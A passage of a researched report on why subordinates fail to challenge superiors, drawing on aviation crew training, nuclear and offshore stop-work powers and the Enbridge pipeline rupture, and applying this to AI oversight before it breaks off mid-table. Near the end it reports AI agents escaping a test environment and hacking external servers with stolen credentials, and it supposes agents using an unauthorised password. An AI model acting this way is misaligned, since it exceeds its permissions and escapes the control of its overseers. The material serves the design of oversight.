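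Eleven years later, an Air Niugini captain became fixated on landing another 737 at Chuuk, in Micronesia, and ignored several automated warnings that he was too low and descending too fast. The aircraft came down in the lagoon short of the runway. As FlightGlobal's *Air Niugini pilots ignored multiple warnings* reports, investigators concluded that under the airline's procedures the copilot should have taken control and abandoned the approach. In both accidents, the copilot had the airline's authority to overrule the captain but did not use it.

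These two cases cannot show how often copilots fail to take over, because a successful takeover seldom leads to an accident report. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (Fabre, 2018) describes a simulator experiment from the 1970s that gives a rough figure for a simpler situation. Captains pretended to lose consciousness during a landing, and nearly one in four copilots failed to take the controls.

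Those first officers did not have to defy anyone, so deference can't be the whole explanation. Some may have been slow to realize what had happened. Fabre thinks a new study probably wouldn't produce such a worrying result, because cockpit organization has changed so much. But a first officer who must also overrule a conscious captain has a harder task than these first officers had.

### Which mistakes go unchallenged

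The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, identified 302 errors in 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990. Its report, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), covers only accidents in which investigators had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. Seventy of the errors were failures by one crew member to catch or challenge another's mistake, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of these 70 cases, the board had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

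The table compares the four most common kinds of original mistake. The percentages are calculated from the board's counts.

| Kind of mistake | Number | Unchallenged | Share unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the wrong target, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling of the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
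| Procedures, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |

The true shares may be higher, because the board counted a failure to challenge only when it had evidence of one. But a mistake that a colleague corrects in time often leads to no accident, so unchallenged mistakes are probably more common in this sample than on ordinary flights.

Captains made 49 of the 51 tactical errors. A first officer who points out a skipped checklist can cite the written procedure, but one who questions a decision may seem to be questioning the captain's authority. Of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors, 20 were failures to act. The board suggests that these are especially hard to challenge because there is no clear moment to speak up. The first officer can keep waiting a few more seconds, hoping the captain will correct the mistake.

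The shift manager's order to hold full power until seven is a decision of this kind. If the order is wrong, the crew's mistake is failing to act, and the operator has four hours to object but no obvious moment to do it.

The board could not tell whether the silent crew members had missed a mistake or had seen it and said nothing. Training people to speak up will not help those who have not noticed the problem. In the experiments on automation bias, adding a second student to watch the instruments made no significant difference, even though neither student outranked the other.

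### Does rank explain the silence?

In 30 of the 37 accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. Pilots usually take turns flying, so one would expect the captain to be flying in about half. Captains may choose to fly in bad weather, so the board removed every accident in which such circumstances could explain why the captain was flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot had been equally likely to be flying, a result of 13 or more would occur about once in 270 times.

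This fits the idea that captains correct first officers more readily than first officers correct captains, but the board drew no conclusion from it. Another possible explanation is that captains make worse decisions when they are flying because they are busier, even if their first officers speak up as often as anyone else. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying.

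Crew members may also find it harder to challenge a leader they don't know well. Of the 16 accidents for which the board had information, seven happened on the captain and first officer's first flight together. Using data from four airlines, the board estimated that only about 3 to 11% of ordinary flights are the pair's first together. An earlier NASA simulator study found that crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors. A reactor crew that regularly works the same shifts may therefore find it easier to disagree than two pilots who met that morning.

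Rank also affects how crew members word their requests. In *Variation in Crew Communication*, Fischer classified 1,569 requests made by captains and first officers. Commands made up 36% of captains' requests and 10% of first officers'. First officers most often used strong hints (27% of their requests), which alerted the captain to a problem or reminded him of a target speed or altitude.

Aero Crew News' *Mitigated Speech on the Flight Deck* describes a scenario researchers have given pilots, in which the weather radar shows heavy precipitation while the aircraft is cruising in cloud. The first officer could give a command, such as "Turn 20 degrees right," or a hint, such as "That looks like heavy rain." The hint may be enough for a captain who is paying attention, but he has to work out what the first officer wants, and he can agree with it without doing anything.

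Fischer and Orasanu (1999) report that, in earlier analyses of simulated flights, both captains and first officers spoke more directly when they knew they had a problem. They also suspected that the kind of mistake affects how directly people speak. Pointing out an obvious error threatens a colleague's professional standing more than pointing out an oversight, and politeness theory predicts that people speak less directly when the threat is greater. If that holds in the cockpit, crews may be less direct about a captain's obvious errors than about oversights.

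Direct wording still fails if the captain discounts the speaker. On First Air flight 6560 in 2011, the first officer noticed that the aircraft was drifting off course, warned the captain repeatedly and suggested going around. The captain knew the Arctic well and thought the nearby magnetic pole was disturbing the instruments. The aircraft crashed, killing 12 people, including both pilots. Fabre attributes the captain's mistake partly to the first officer's relative inexperience, which led the captain to judge the warnings by who gave them rather than by their content. Like that captain, a shift manager might have a specific and plausible reason to distrust the instruments.

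According to Fabre, the first officer on Korean Air cargo flight 8509 noticed the captain's error but said nothing for fear of reprisal. Assertiveness training would have been more relevant there than on the First Air flight, where the captain was the one who needed to change.

Crews would not necessarily be safer without a leader. Fabre cites the 2009 landing on the Hudson River as a case where hierarchy helped, and the loss of the Rio–Paris flight, with two first officers at the controls, as one where its absence was disastrous. Captains can also defer too much. The NTSB study mentions a 1990 collision at Detroit that investigators blamed partly on "a virtual reversal of roles" between the two pilots.

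### What the reviews found

Reviewers of crew resource management (CRM) training usually sort the results into four levels: whether trainees liked it, what they learned, how they behaved afterward, and whether the organization became safer. Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at another. A pilot may enjoy the course, agree that copilots should speak up, and do so when an instructor is watching, but still stay silent on a real flight.

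Three reviews cover much of the evidence. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) examined 58 published accounts from aviation. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) added 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) statistically combined the results of 16 studies.

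| Level | Salas and colleagues | *Does crew resource management training work?* | O'Connor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Generally positive | Generally positive | Average of 4 out of 5 |
| Learning | Improved | Mixed | Large effect on attitudes, medium effect on knowledge |
| Behavior | Improved | Mixed | Large effect |

By convention, a medium effect is about 0.5 standard deviations and a large one about 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 69% of untrained people when the effect is medium and about 79% when it is large.

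That would be an impressive result for a short course, but it is hard to reconcile with the mixed findings in the 2006 review. That review covered more industries, some of them new to the training, which may explain part of the difference. An average can also be large even when some studies found no effect. And studies with clear, positive numbers are more likely to be published and usable in a meta-analysis, so the true effect could be smaller than 0.8.

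These figures describe CRM training as a whole, which is a more basic problem for the pump example. CRM covers briefings, workload, leadership and communication as well as challenging a superior. A crew could greatly improve its behavior score by briefing better and sharing out tasks, while the copilot stayed just as reluctant to contradict the captain. To learn whether the challenge training works, researchers would have to measure challenges separately, preferably with a captain who has secretly agreed to make a mistake.

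The NTSB recommended simulator training in which the flying pilot deliberately makes an error, so that the monitoring pilot can practice challenging it. It pointed out that in an ordinary session the flying pilot may fly well, leaving nothing to challenge. It recognized that practicing mistakes could teach bad habits, but thought the benefits outweighed the risk.

The effects also seem to fade. Research by NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration found that, without regular refresher training, pilots' attitudes tended to return to what they had been before the course. In 1993, three of eight US airlines in a pilots' union survey gave pilots no full simulated flights when promoting them to first officer, although that is when they become responsible for monitoring a captain.

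More recently, in a doctoral dissertation, Perkins analyzed data from 1,600 experienced pilots at a leading US airline and concluded that advanced training in interpersonal skills reduces "self-silencing", when pilots hold back something they think they should say. The training covered subjects such as bias and psychological safety, the sense that one can speak without being punished for it. Encouragingly, even experienced pilots seem to benefit, though less self-silencing does not necessarily mean that they challenge captains more effectively in an emergency.

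Culture may limit how far any of these results carry over. Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, describe three cultures that matter in the cockpit: those of the pilots' profession, the airline and the country. A course that works where juniors already speak fairly freely may do less at an airline that punishes them for it. At Watts Bar, the crew and the shift manager did voice their doubts, so training them to speak up would not have addressed what went wrong.

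### Why accident rates cannot settle the question

The 2006 review could not determine whether the training had made organizations safer. Accidents are so rare that even a large benefit would be hard to see.

If crew-related accidents continued at the rate in the NTSB study, 37 in 13 years, an airline with a tenth of US flights and an average risk would expect about 1.4 in five years. If training halved that risk, the airline would expect 0.7 and would still have about a 51% chance of at least one accident. Without training, it would have about a 24% chance of none. A good five-year record is therefore weak evidence that the airline's course works.

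Industry-wide data cover more accidents but have no untrained group for comparison. US passenger deaths fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88. CRM was spreading during part of this time, but so were safer aircraft and better equipment. In January 1994 the NTSB was still urging the government to make comprehensive training mandatory, so many of the pilots flying in those earlier years had probably never had it.

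Accidents in which crews failed to use the training are equally hard to interpret. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 169 accidents involving major US airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those, about 15 accidents, the pilots had not applied CRM principles correctly. In the 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people, the captain gave a wrong order after a sudden change in the wind and the first officer did not question it. These cases show that the problem persisted, but not how many other crews avoided an accident because someone spoke up.

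Medicine ought to offer better tests of this training than aviation does, because hospitals have many more patients in danger than airlines have aircraft in danger, and can train some teams before others. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, combined studies from acute care, including any that measured patients' outcomes. They drew cautious conclusions and called for stronger designs, more precise and consistent measures, and long-term studies across several hospitals and specialties.

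The evidence is even thinner for nuclear control rooms. The 2006 review covered five fields, including nuclear power, and found mixed effects on learning and behavior both across and within them. A plant would take a risk by assuming that the large effect in the meta-analysis applied to its own crews. It could test them fairly cheaply, though, since reactor crews already train on simulators. An instructor could play a shift manager who orders the crew to hold full power despite a warning, and record who objects, how directly, and how soon.

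### Does a machine's warning make it easier to speak up?

An automated warning probably makes it easier for a first officer to challenge a captain. A first officer who doubts the captain's approach has to choose a moment to speak, and the NTSB thought that the lack of one helps explain why first officers stay silent. A warning provides that moment. It also gives the first officer more than an opinion to set against the captain's, and it may embarrass the captain less, since the first officer can point to the warning without seeming to make a personal criticism.

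But a warning also makes it easy to hint at an action without recommending it. The copilot at Überlingen reported the collision warning to the others without telling them to climb. An operator who says "The program still recommends stopping the pump" likewise gives the shift manager a fact that he may already know. Under CRM, the operator would add "and I think we should do it."

A junior crew member may also say less when a loud automated voice has already told the captain to pull up, because repeating the warning can seem pointless. Staying silent would be a mistake if the captain has stopped listening to the alarm but might still respond to a colleague, or if he takes the silence for agreement. Fabre describes a related bias, in which people overestimate how much others agree with them, and notes that higher-ranking leaders hear less open criticism.

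Warnings sounded on Garuda flight 200, and the copilot called for a go-around twice, but he did not take control. The Air Niugini copilot didn't take control either, although several warnings supported him. These cases suggest that a warning is not always enough to overcome a junior's reluctance to take over. They don't show that warnings have no effect, because flights on which a warning did overcome that reluctance would not have crashed.

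An experiment could separate these possibilities. First officers would fly a simulated approach with a captain who had secret instructions to continue no matter what happened. Half the crews would hear ground-proximity warnings, and the other half would have only their instruments. Researchers could compare how soon the first officers objected, whether they called for a specific action, and how many took control. The instruments should show clear signs of danger to the group without warnings. Otherwise the experiment would mostly measure whether a warning helps people notice the problem.

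### Treating automation as a member of the crew

Shively and colleagues propose extending CRM to automation. They argue that machines that can suggest courses of action and monitor both the pilots and the surroundings have become more like teammates than tools. People and machines should therefore back each other up and keep each other informed, as members of a good crew do. Two-way communication would support this by letting a pilot question the system as well as receive its output, and so would a working agreement that settles in advance who does what.

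Some CRM habits would transfer easily. In a good crew, someone with important information tries different ways of passing it on until it has clearly been received. The pump program could do the same by displaying an unacknowledged recommendation to the supervisor and then to the shift technical advisor. This would help if the shift manager had not seen the warning, but less if the manager had seen it and disagreed. The 15 alerts at Yogyakarta suggest that repetition alone can achieve very little.

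Two-way communication might be more useful in that case. The manager could enter that technicians replaced the sensor yesterday, and the program could recalculate the chance of a failure or show that a second sensor agreed with the first. Either response would break the deadlock by making the disagreement about evidence.

Unlike a junior officer's warnings, a machine's aren't softened by fear for a career or concern for the captain's feelings, so the machine needs no assertiveness training. The people who work with it may need some training, however. A crew that thinks of the machine as a trusted colleague might check it less, which is how automation bias begins. A captain used to overruling juniors might also overrule the machine for the same poor reasons.

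Automation can also make it harder for crew members to monitor each other. The NTSB noted that one pilot can't easily see what the other types into a flight computer, whereas both can see a hand on a lever. Under CRM, the pilot says what he is about to enter and the other confirms it. At a reactor, an operator who queries the program privately could read the question and answer aloud, so that the shift manager and crew learn of the recommendation at the same time.

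## Which powers and roles let people act without the supervisor's consent?

Control rooms can give staff a formal power to stop an operation, much as an airline can authorize a copilot to take the controls from a captain. Without that prior authorization, the copilot would be disobeying. Control rooms can also assign the warning to an adviser whom the supervisor does not command. Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, had both arrangements in 2010, when one of its oil pipelines broke at Marshall, Michigan. Its control center staff still explained away the leak alarms for 17 hours and restarted the broken line twice.

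### Permission to break the license

Until the early 1980s, US regulations did not let reactor licensees depart from their licenses under any conditions. During the Three Mile Island accident, the crew needed to keep nitrogen out of the core by isolating the accumulators, tanks that use nitrogen pressure to push water into the reactor. The plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its license, prohibited isolating them because nobody had foreseen the need. When the NRC proposed an exception in 1982, it noted that licensees had hesitated to depart from their licenses even in emergencies.

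Under a narrow exception, a plant may take "reasonable action" that departs from its license in an emergency when the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no adequate action within the license is immediately apparent. The eCFR has almost the same wording for plants licensed under the newer US framework.

A review group had recommended that the most senior people available from both the company and the NRC agree to any departure first. The NRC rejected a role for its own staff because that would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the agency, and the NRC employees on site might not be qualified to judge. The rule instead requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator. Commissioner Gilinsky had argued for a senior operator, saying that ordinary operators did not train on the reasons behind the technical specifications. The NRC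 also promised to review each use of the rule afterward and to penalize a plant only if its action had been unreasonable in the circumstances.

According to the NRC's draft guidance, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision to depart from these rules passes to more senior company staff if they are available. They do not need an operator's license or a senior operator's agreement. Some plants had adopted a security plan template that required even the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval. The NRC let plants keep this safeguard but did not require it. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* lists the final guidance under October 29, 2008.

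A superior can therefore take over the decision before the senior operator makes it. The rule wouldn't help the operator in the pump example anyway, because it frees a plant from a written limit, and lowering power breaks no license condition. The operator's obstacle is a contrary order.

### Cutting power and stopping work

Grid operators sometimes have to cut load, or disconnect some customers, to keep the whole network from collapsing. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting itself or instructing others. Companies must follow these instructions unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

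"Transmission operator" here means a company, so the rule covers which company must obey which. It is less clear about what a dispatcher can do when their own manager objects. An older standard addressed this more explicitly by requiring companies to give their operating staff the authority to act in real time.

The blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows that operators need reliable information as well as the authority to act. Investigators concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron could have kept the failure from spreading. The local operators had the authority to do it, but their alarm software had failed and they did not know how serious the situation was. The investigators also recommended protection from lawsuits and retaliation for operators who cut load under approved guidelines.

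Offshore oil and gas workers have the broadest power. The US rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, requires companies to let all personnel stop work or decline a task "without fear of reprisal" when there is an imminent risk or danger. The rule defines such a risk or danger as anything that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

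A superior can reverse the stop, but repeating the order is not enough. According to FindLaw's copy of the same rule, work may resume once the person with ultimate work authority on the facility determines that the danger is absent or over. Someone must then record the decision in writing as soon as practicable. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue, whereas managers at Watts Bar had put it on the operators who wanted to stop.

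| Power | Who holds it | When it applies | What a superior can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depart from a reactor license | A senior operator, or more senior staff if available | An emergency with no adequate alternative within the license | Take over the decision |
| Cut load on the grid | The transmission company, through its control room | When reliability requires it | Depends largely on company policy |
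| Stop work offshore | Everyone | Imminent risk of serious harm | Resume work after finding no danger, and record the decision |
| Shut down an Enbridge pipeline (2010) | The control center operator | Set conditions, or any safety reason | Approve a restart |

If the pump operator worked under the offshore rule, the argument would depend on the meaning of "reasonably be expected". In the earlier calculation, an 8.7% chance of seal failure justifies stopping, but many people would not say they expect a seal with those odds to fail. Plant managers who wanted operators to stop at such odds would have to say so, preferably with a number.

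Published counts of how often workers use stop-work authority are hard to find and would be hard to interpret, since few stops at a site could mean that the work is safe or that workers are afraid to stop it. Written decisions to resume work could be more useful, because a company could use them to check how quickly each supervisor restarted work and how often the danger turned out to be real.

There is better evidence about what discourages people. The Watts Bar interviews showed that employees with the authority to stop work may still worry about their standing with managers. A rule can prohibit reprisals such as dismissal, but it is much harder to stop a manager from quietly thinking less of someone.

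### The pipeline breaks at Marshall

Enbridge controlled its pipelines in Canada and the United States from one room in Edmonton, Alberta. Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Indiana to Sarnia, Ontario. On the evening of July 25, 2010, it ruptured in a wetland at Marshall during the last minute of a planned shutdown. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reconstructs what the control center did next.

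The operator had pressure and flow readings from instruments along the line, and alarms from separate leak-detection software. The software compared those readings with the values that a computer model of the pipeline predicted, and raised an alarm if too much oil seemed to be missing. The most severe type of alarm appeared after five minutes.

The software could mistake column separation, a harmless condition, for a leak. Column separation happens when the pressure in a pipeline falls low enough that some of the oil turns to vapor and leaves a gap in the liquid. Pumping in more oil closes the gap, but it makes the spill worse if the pipe is broken.

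| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe breaks and three alarms appear almost at once |
| By 6:03 p.m. | The software gives its most severe leak alarm |
| 6:05 p.m. | An analyst attributes the alarm to column separation |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident reports a strong smell of gas or oil to 911 |
| July 26, 4:04 a.m. | The night shift restarts the line |
| 5:03 a.m. | The night shift stops it again |
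| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | The night shift runs the line a second time |
| 10:16 a.m. | A shift lead asks a regional manager about sending someone to look |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker reports oil in a creek |

About 843,000 gallons spilled. Enbridge pumped about 683,000 of them (81%) into the broken line during the two restarts. By the time the NTSB published its findings, the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

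### What the shutdown rule required

Enbridge had faced this confusion before, in 1991, when another of its lines broke at Grand Rapids, Minnesota. The Edmonton control center blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. The line spilled 1.7 million gallons. Enbridge then adopted what staff called the ten-minute rule, which required operators to shut a line down if they could not explain an abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes.

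By 2010 several procedures contained this ten-minute limit. If an operator suspected column separation and could not restore the column in that time, he had to stop the line and close its valves. The shift lead then had to send field staff to check for a leak. If they found none, the line could restart only with the on-call supervisor's permission.

Another procedure listed "leak triggers", such as a sudden pressure drop, a pump station shutting itself down or an active leak alarm. Three triggers together required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to the field. The operator on duty when the pipe broke received all three. The line was already stopping, so following the procedure would mainly have sent someone to Marshall that evening.

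Enbridge's rules were a kind of precedence rule, because they required the operator to act on unresolved warnings without first persuading anyone that the warnings were true. Like the aviation rule on collision warnings, they applied to a specific set of signals. But the aviation rule forbids pilots to maneuver against the warning whatever the controller says, while Enbridge's staff had found ways to explain a warning before the rules took effect.

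### How ten minutes became an hour

The operator on the first shift had 29 years' experience but was requalifying after six months' leave. He attributed the first alarms to the shutdown. When the analyst blamed column separation and the leak alarm then cleared, the operator and his mentor stopped worrying. But leak alarms always cleared when a line stopped, because the oil was no longer flowing, so the cleared alarm did not show whether the pipe was intact.

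The night operator said nobody had told him about those alarms. He expected a difficult start because one pump station was out of service. The first leak alarm appeared eight minutes after he restarted the line, and a second analyst again blamed column separation. At 4:24 a.m. the operator reported that the line had been running for more than ten minutes with almost no pressure beyond Marshall. A shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping.

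Another operator then mentioned a draft procedure she had used earlier that year on a line the company had deliberately drained. It let operators estimate how long a partly empty line would take to fill, and the ten-minute limit began only after that time had passed. The shift lead knew it was a draft. He also didn't follow it fully, because it called for the estimate before startup and he made his while the pumps were running. He estimated that the line would take 20 minutes to fill, but it ran for 59 minutes.

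The night operator told the operator at the receiving terminal in Sarnia that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." At the time, he was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the line started. Another procedure required staff to treat a difference of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

At 6:35 a.m. a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, and the analyst joined. The analyst said the alarm was "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor saw a choice between declaring a leak and trying again. Nobody had gone to look at the pipe when the supervisor decided, "To me it sounds like you need to try again and monitor it."

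The Sarnia operator could hardly believe they meant to restart. He later said he had raised a possible leak with both shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed it, and that he then dropped the matter because he was busy. After the second attempt failed, the night operator told him, "Something about this feels wrong."

On the next shift, a new operator found the previous evening's large pressure drop in the records and told his shift lead at once. Another shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager did not think it necessary. He said nobody had phoned about a spill, and he was willing to let the control center start the line a third time. Residents had been calling 911 since the previous night, but the dispatchers had not contacted Enbridge.

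The Canadian regulator, the National Energy Board, also found that Enbridge had repeatedly misinterpreted the alarms and had not followed its approved procedures.

### Why the evidence did not change their minds

The analysts' explanation was hard to disprove from the screen. A rupture and a column separation both leave a void in the pipe, so the software could report column separation in either case, which made that report weak evidence against a rupture. The night analyst still used it as a reason to discard the leak alarm.

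The staff's experience also misled them. The night analyst said that about three of the five calls in a typical shift turned out to be column separation. But that was the rate for the whole network, so the staff were using the wrong base rate, in terms of the earlier pump calculation. Enbridge had attributed only three earlier alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. Column separation is more common on high ground, and the land near Marshall is fairly flat.

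Pumping was a rough test for a leak, since an intact pipe eventually fills and its pressure rises. Each minute without pressure made it more likely that the pipe was leaking, which is a good reason for a time limit. But pumping into a broken pipe also spilled oil, and Enbridge lost an average of about 7,500 gallons a minute during the two restarts. If the night shift had stopped after ten minutes and kept the line closed, it would have pumped out roughly 75,000 gallons instead of 683,000.

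Enbridge had a maintenance shop in Marshall, and one of its employees confirmed the spill within 24 minutes of the gas worker's call. Waiting half an hour for someone to look would have been a far less risky way to test for a leak. This is the strongest practical argument against the supervisor's decision, because it holds even if column separation was the more likely explanation.

### Why the operator's power was not enough

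Enbridge's operators could shut down a line for any reason they thought was in the interest of safety. The night operator had this power and suspected a leak, but in the conversations the NTSB quotes, he mentioned his suspicions only to the Sarnia operator, who could not order a search. The night operator had three and a half years' experience and assumed the shift leads knew at least as much as he did. Enbridge required operators, but not shift leads, to demonstrate their technical skill regularly. One of the shift leads described himself as first and foremost a "people leader".

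The analyst later told investigators that judging the pressures was the operator's job. Under his flowchart, he was supposed to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision about starting the line to the operator. But the control center's procedures, which a different group had written, led staff to expect a verdict of "valid" or "false" from him. Once he said "false", they stopped looking for another explanation.

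Each person could therefore believe that someone better placed had ruled out a leak. The NTSB concluded that the supervisor and the analyst had in effect swapped roles. It compared them to the crew of a passenger ship that ran aground in Alaska in 2007, after an officer on his first watch let an experienced helmsman who had no mate's license navigate.

This case was more a dispute over a fact than a conflict between safety and production. The NTSB's account contains no order to keep oil flowing despite a known leak. The case still resembles the pump example, because the automated warning was right, people with authority over the operator told him to carry on, and he had the formal power to refuse. It suggests that such a power is little help to an operator who has doubts but defers to other people's expertise.

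After the accident, Enbridge prohibited operators and supervisors from overriding approved procedures, and it gave on-call managers specific questions to ask. It added technical specialists to support the shift leads and told the leak analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid. That should keep analysts from proposing another restart, but a wrong verdict could still end the discussion. The stricter ten-minute rule is probably the more important change, as long as staff cannot restart the ten minutes by offering a new explanation.

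### Advisers who can raise an alarm or cancel one

The Marshall analysts reported to the information technology department, outside the operators' chain of command. People often recommend this kind of independence for safety advisers, but the analysts made the outcome worse, partly because their advice could cancel a warning as well as support it.

Suppose two people each miss 20% of real leaks and wrongly suspect a leak in 5% of sound lines, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If either can stop the line alone, a leak goes undetected only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time, but they will stop a sound line about 10% of the time. If both must agree to stop it, they miss 36% of leaks but almost never stop a sound line.

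At Marshall, the software's alarm had little effect unless the analyst agreed with it. Missing a danger there was much worse than stopping, and in such cases an adviser should be able to start a shutdown or a field check but not cancel one alone. Even with that rule, the analysts' second opinion would have had limited value, because they looked mainly at the output of the software whose alarm they were judging.

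### The shift technical advisor and the French safety engineer

The best-known advisory role in a nuclear control room is the shift technical advisor (STA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to provide one from 1980, so that someone could stand back from the controls while the crew worked through its procedures.

In 1985 an NRC policy statement allowed one person with the necessary education to serve as both senior operator and STA. The agency preferred this arrangement but let plants keep a separate adviser. Combining the roles makes sense because a senior operator knows the plant and the crew and is already in the control room. The separate STA at Davis-Besse arrived too late to influence the crew's main decision.

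An STA who also supervises the crew is less independent, because he may have helped make the decision he is supposed to question. He also has two jobs to do in an emergency, when a second opinion is most valuable. The simulator studies described earlier support having someone free to watch the readings, although the separate adviser was not always the most cautious person in the room.

After Three Mile Island, Électricité de France, which runs the French reactors, created a safety engineer's post separate from the shift manager's. The engineer assesses the reactor's condition independently of the shift manager, and the two regularly compare their conclusions. The shift manager still decides how to run the plant, but if they cannot agree, the dispute goes to plant management. In an accident, the engineer comes to the control room and monitors the plant using a separate procedure.

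Regular comparison probably makes disagreement easier. Questioning the shift manager is an ordinary part of the safety engineer's job, so it need not look like an accusation. The comparisons also give both people practice at resolving disputes before a serious one arises. An American shift technical advisor whose advice nobody requests between emergencies gets less of this practice.

The French arrangement is weaker at night if the safety engineer is on call, because the pump crew has to either wait for him to arrive or describe the readings to him by telephone. Plant management may also be a poor judge of the dispute, since it is responsible for electricity production as well as safety. At Watts Bar, the pressure came from managers outside the control room. Appealing to them would have been useless unless the operators could keep the plant in a safe condition until someone more independent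 had decided.

### Nurses who carried an algorithm's warnings

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina offers a rare example of people whose job was to bring a machine's warnings to their superiors. In 2018, the hospital introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. The system used patients' records to estimate their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched the results on a tablet and telephoned the doctor about high-risk patients, since the system did not alert doctors directly. The doctor then decided whether to begin treatment.

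Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied this arrangement in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), using interviews and observation. They found that before calling a doctor about a score, the nurses looked through the patient's chart so they could answer questions. The nurses also learned to time their calls well and speak tactfully, because some doctors resented a call from a nurse outside their department about a patient they had already examined.

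The nurses' work made the warnings more useful. A doctor can easily dismiss an alert on a screen, especially after many false ones, but a nurse on the telephone can explain why this patient's result deserves attention. The nurse can also learn that the doctor has already ordered treatment, which the system may not show. A similar go-between would help if the shift manager had stopped reading the pump program's recommendations.

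The arrangement also had drawbacks. Reading the chart and waiting until a busy doctor can talk both take time. If a nurse delays a call and the patient gets worse, it may be unclear whether she, the doctor or the hospital is responsible. A nurse who reads the chart first may also decide that the warning doesn't justify a call, which would give her the same power to cancel it that the leak analysts had. The hospital had also relied on the nurses' tact without fully planning for it, so another hospital could copy the software and the job description but get worse results.

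Elish and Watkins did not set out to measure whether patients recovered more often, which would require a comparison with doctors who received the same alerts directly. The doctors also had not ordered anyone to withhold treatment, so a nurse who called was interrupting a superior but not disobeying an order.

The nurses could not start treatment if a doctor disagreed. Similarly, an STA in the pump example could explain the warning to the shift manager but could not order the pump stopped. The plant would have to decide in advance what happens if the manager is not persuaded. It could, for instance, let the STA require a second instrument check within half an hour, and have the crew lower power if the check is not done by then.

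## What should AI oversight borrow from control rooms?

When a warning conflicts with an order, AI may be advising the people who run a dangerous plant, as the pump program does, or it may be the hazard itself. AI companies now use their own models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on the company's computers with little supervision. Automated monitors warn staff when an agent does something it should not, but a manager who wants the work finished may tell the staff to let it continue.

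The evidence from control rooms applies fairly directly to the first use, because the operators, the equipment and the chain of command stay the same. It applies to the second only by analogy, since the monitor may be the same kind of machine as the agents it watches.

### AI that advises plant operators

Unlike the pump program, a current AI model could explain its recommendation, answer the shift manager's objections and suggest a smaller power reduction. The operator would still need some backing other than the machine, such as a rule on what the crew may do in response to a credible warning before any procedural limit is reached.

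The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with part of this problem. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating. An AI that monitors a reactor pump could qualify. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse the system's output, and stop it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

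These provisions would help an operator who thinks the pump program is wrong, but would do little for one who thinks it is right, because they do not let the operator follow its advice against a manager's order. The training experiment with students suggested that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses it lists, including energy supply, and on August 2, 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A plant therefore has to check the amended timetable to see when the duties apply to it.

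### From an alert to a decision

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include an AI company's monitoring of its own agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the risks from such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In one incident since then, which OpenAI revealed in July 2026, a large group of its agents got out of a test environment and, with stolen login details, hacked into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

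Suppose a company has 200 agents running experiments over a weekend and needs the results to launch a product on Monday. At 2 a.m. on Saturday, a monitor reports that six agents have logged in to another team's server with a password nobody gave them. The project lead wants them to continue. The password may have been in a shared file, and losing the weekend would delay the launch.

The company could handle the alert as follows. The times are illustrative and would need testing.

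| Time after the alert | What happens | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Software suspends the six agents, saves their work and blocks the password. The other 194 continue. | The on-call safety engineer can extend the pause to more agents |
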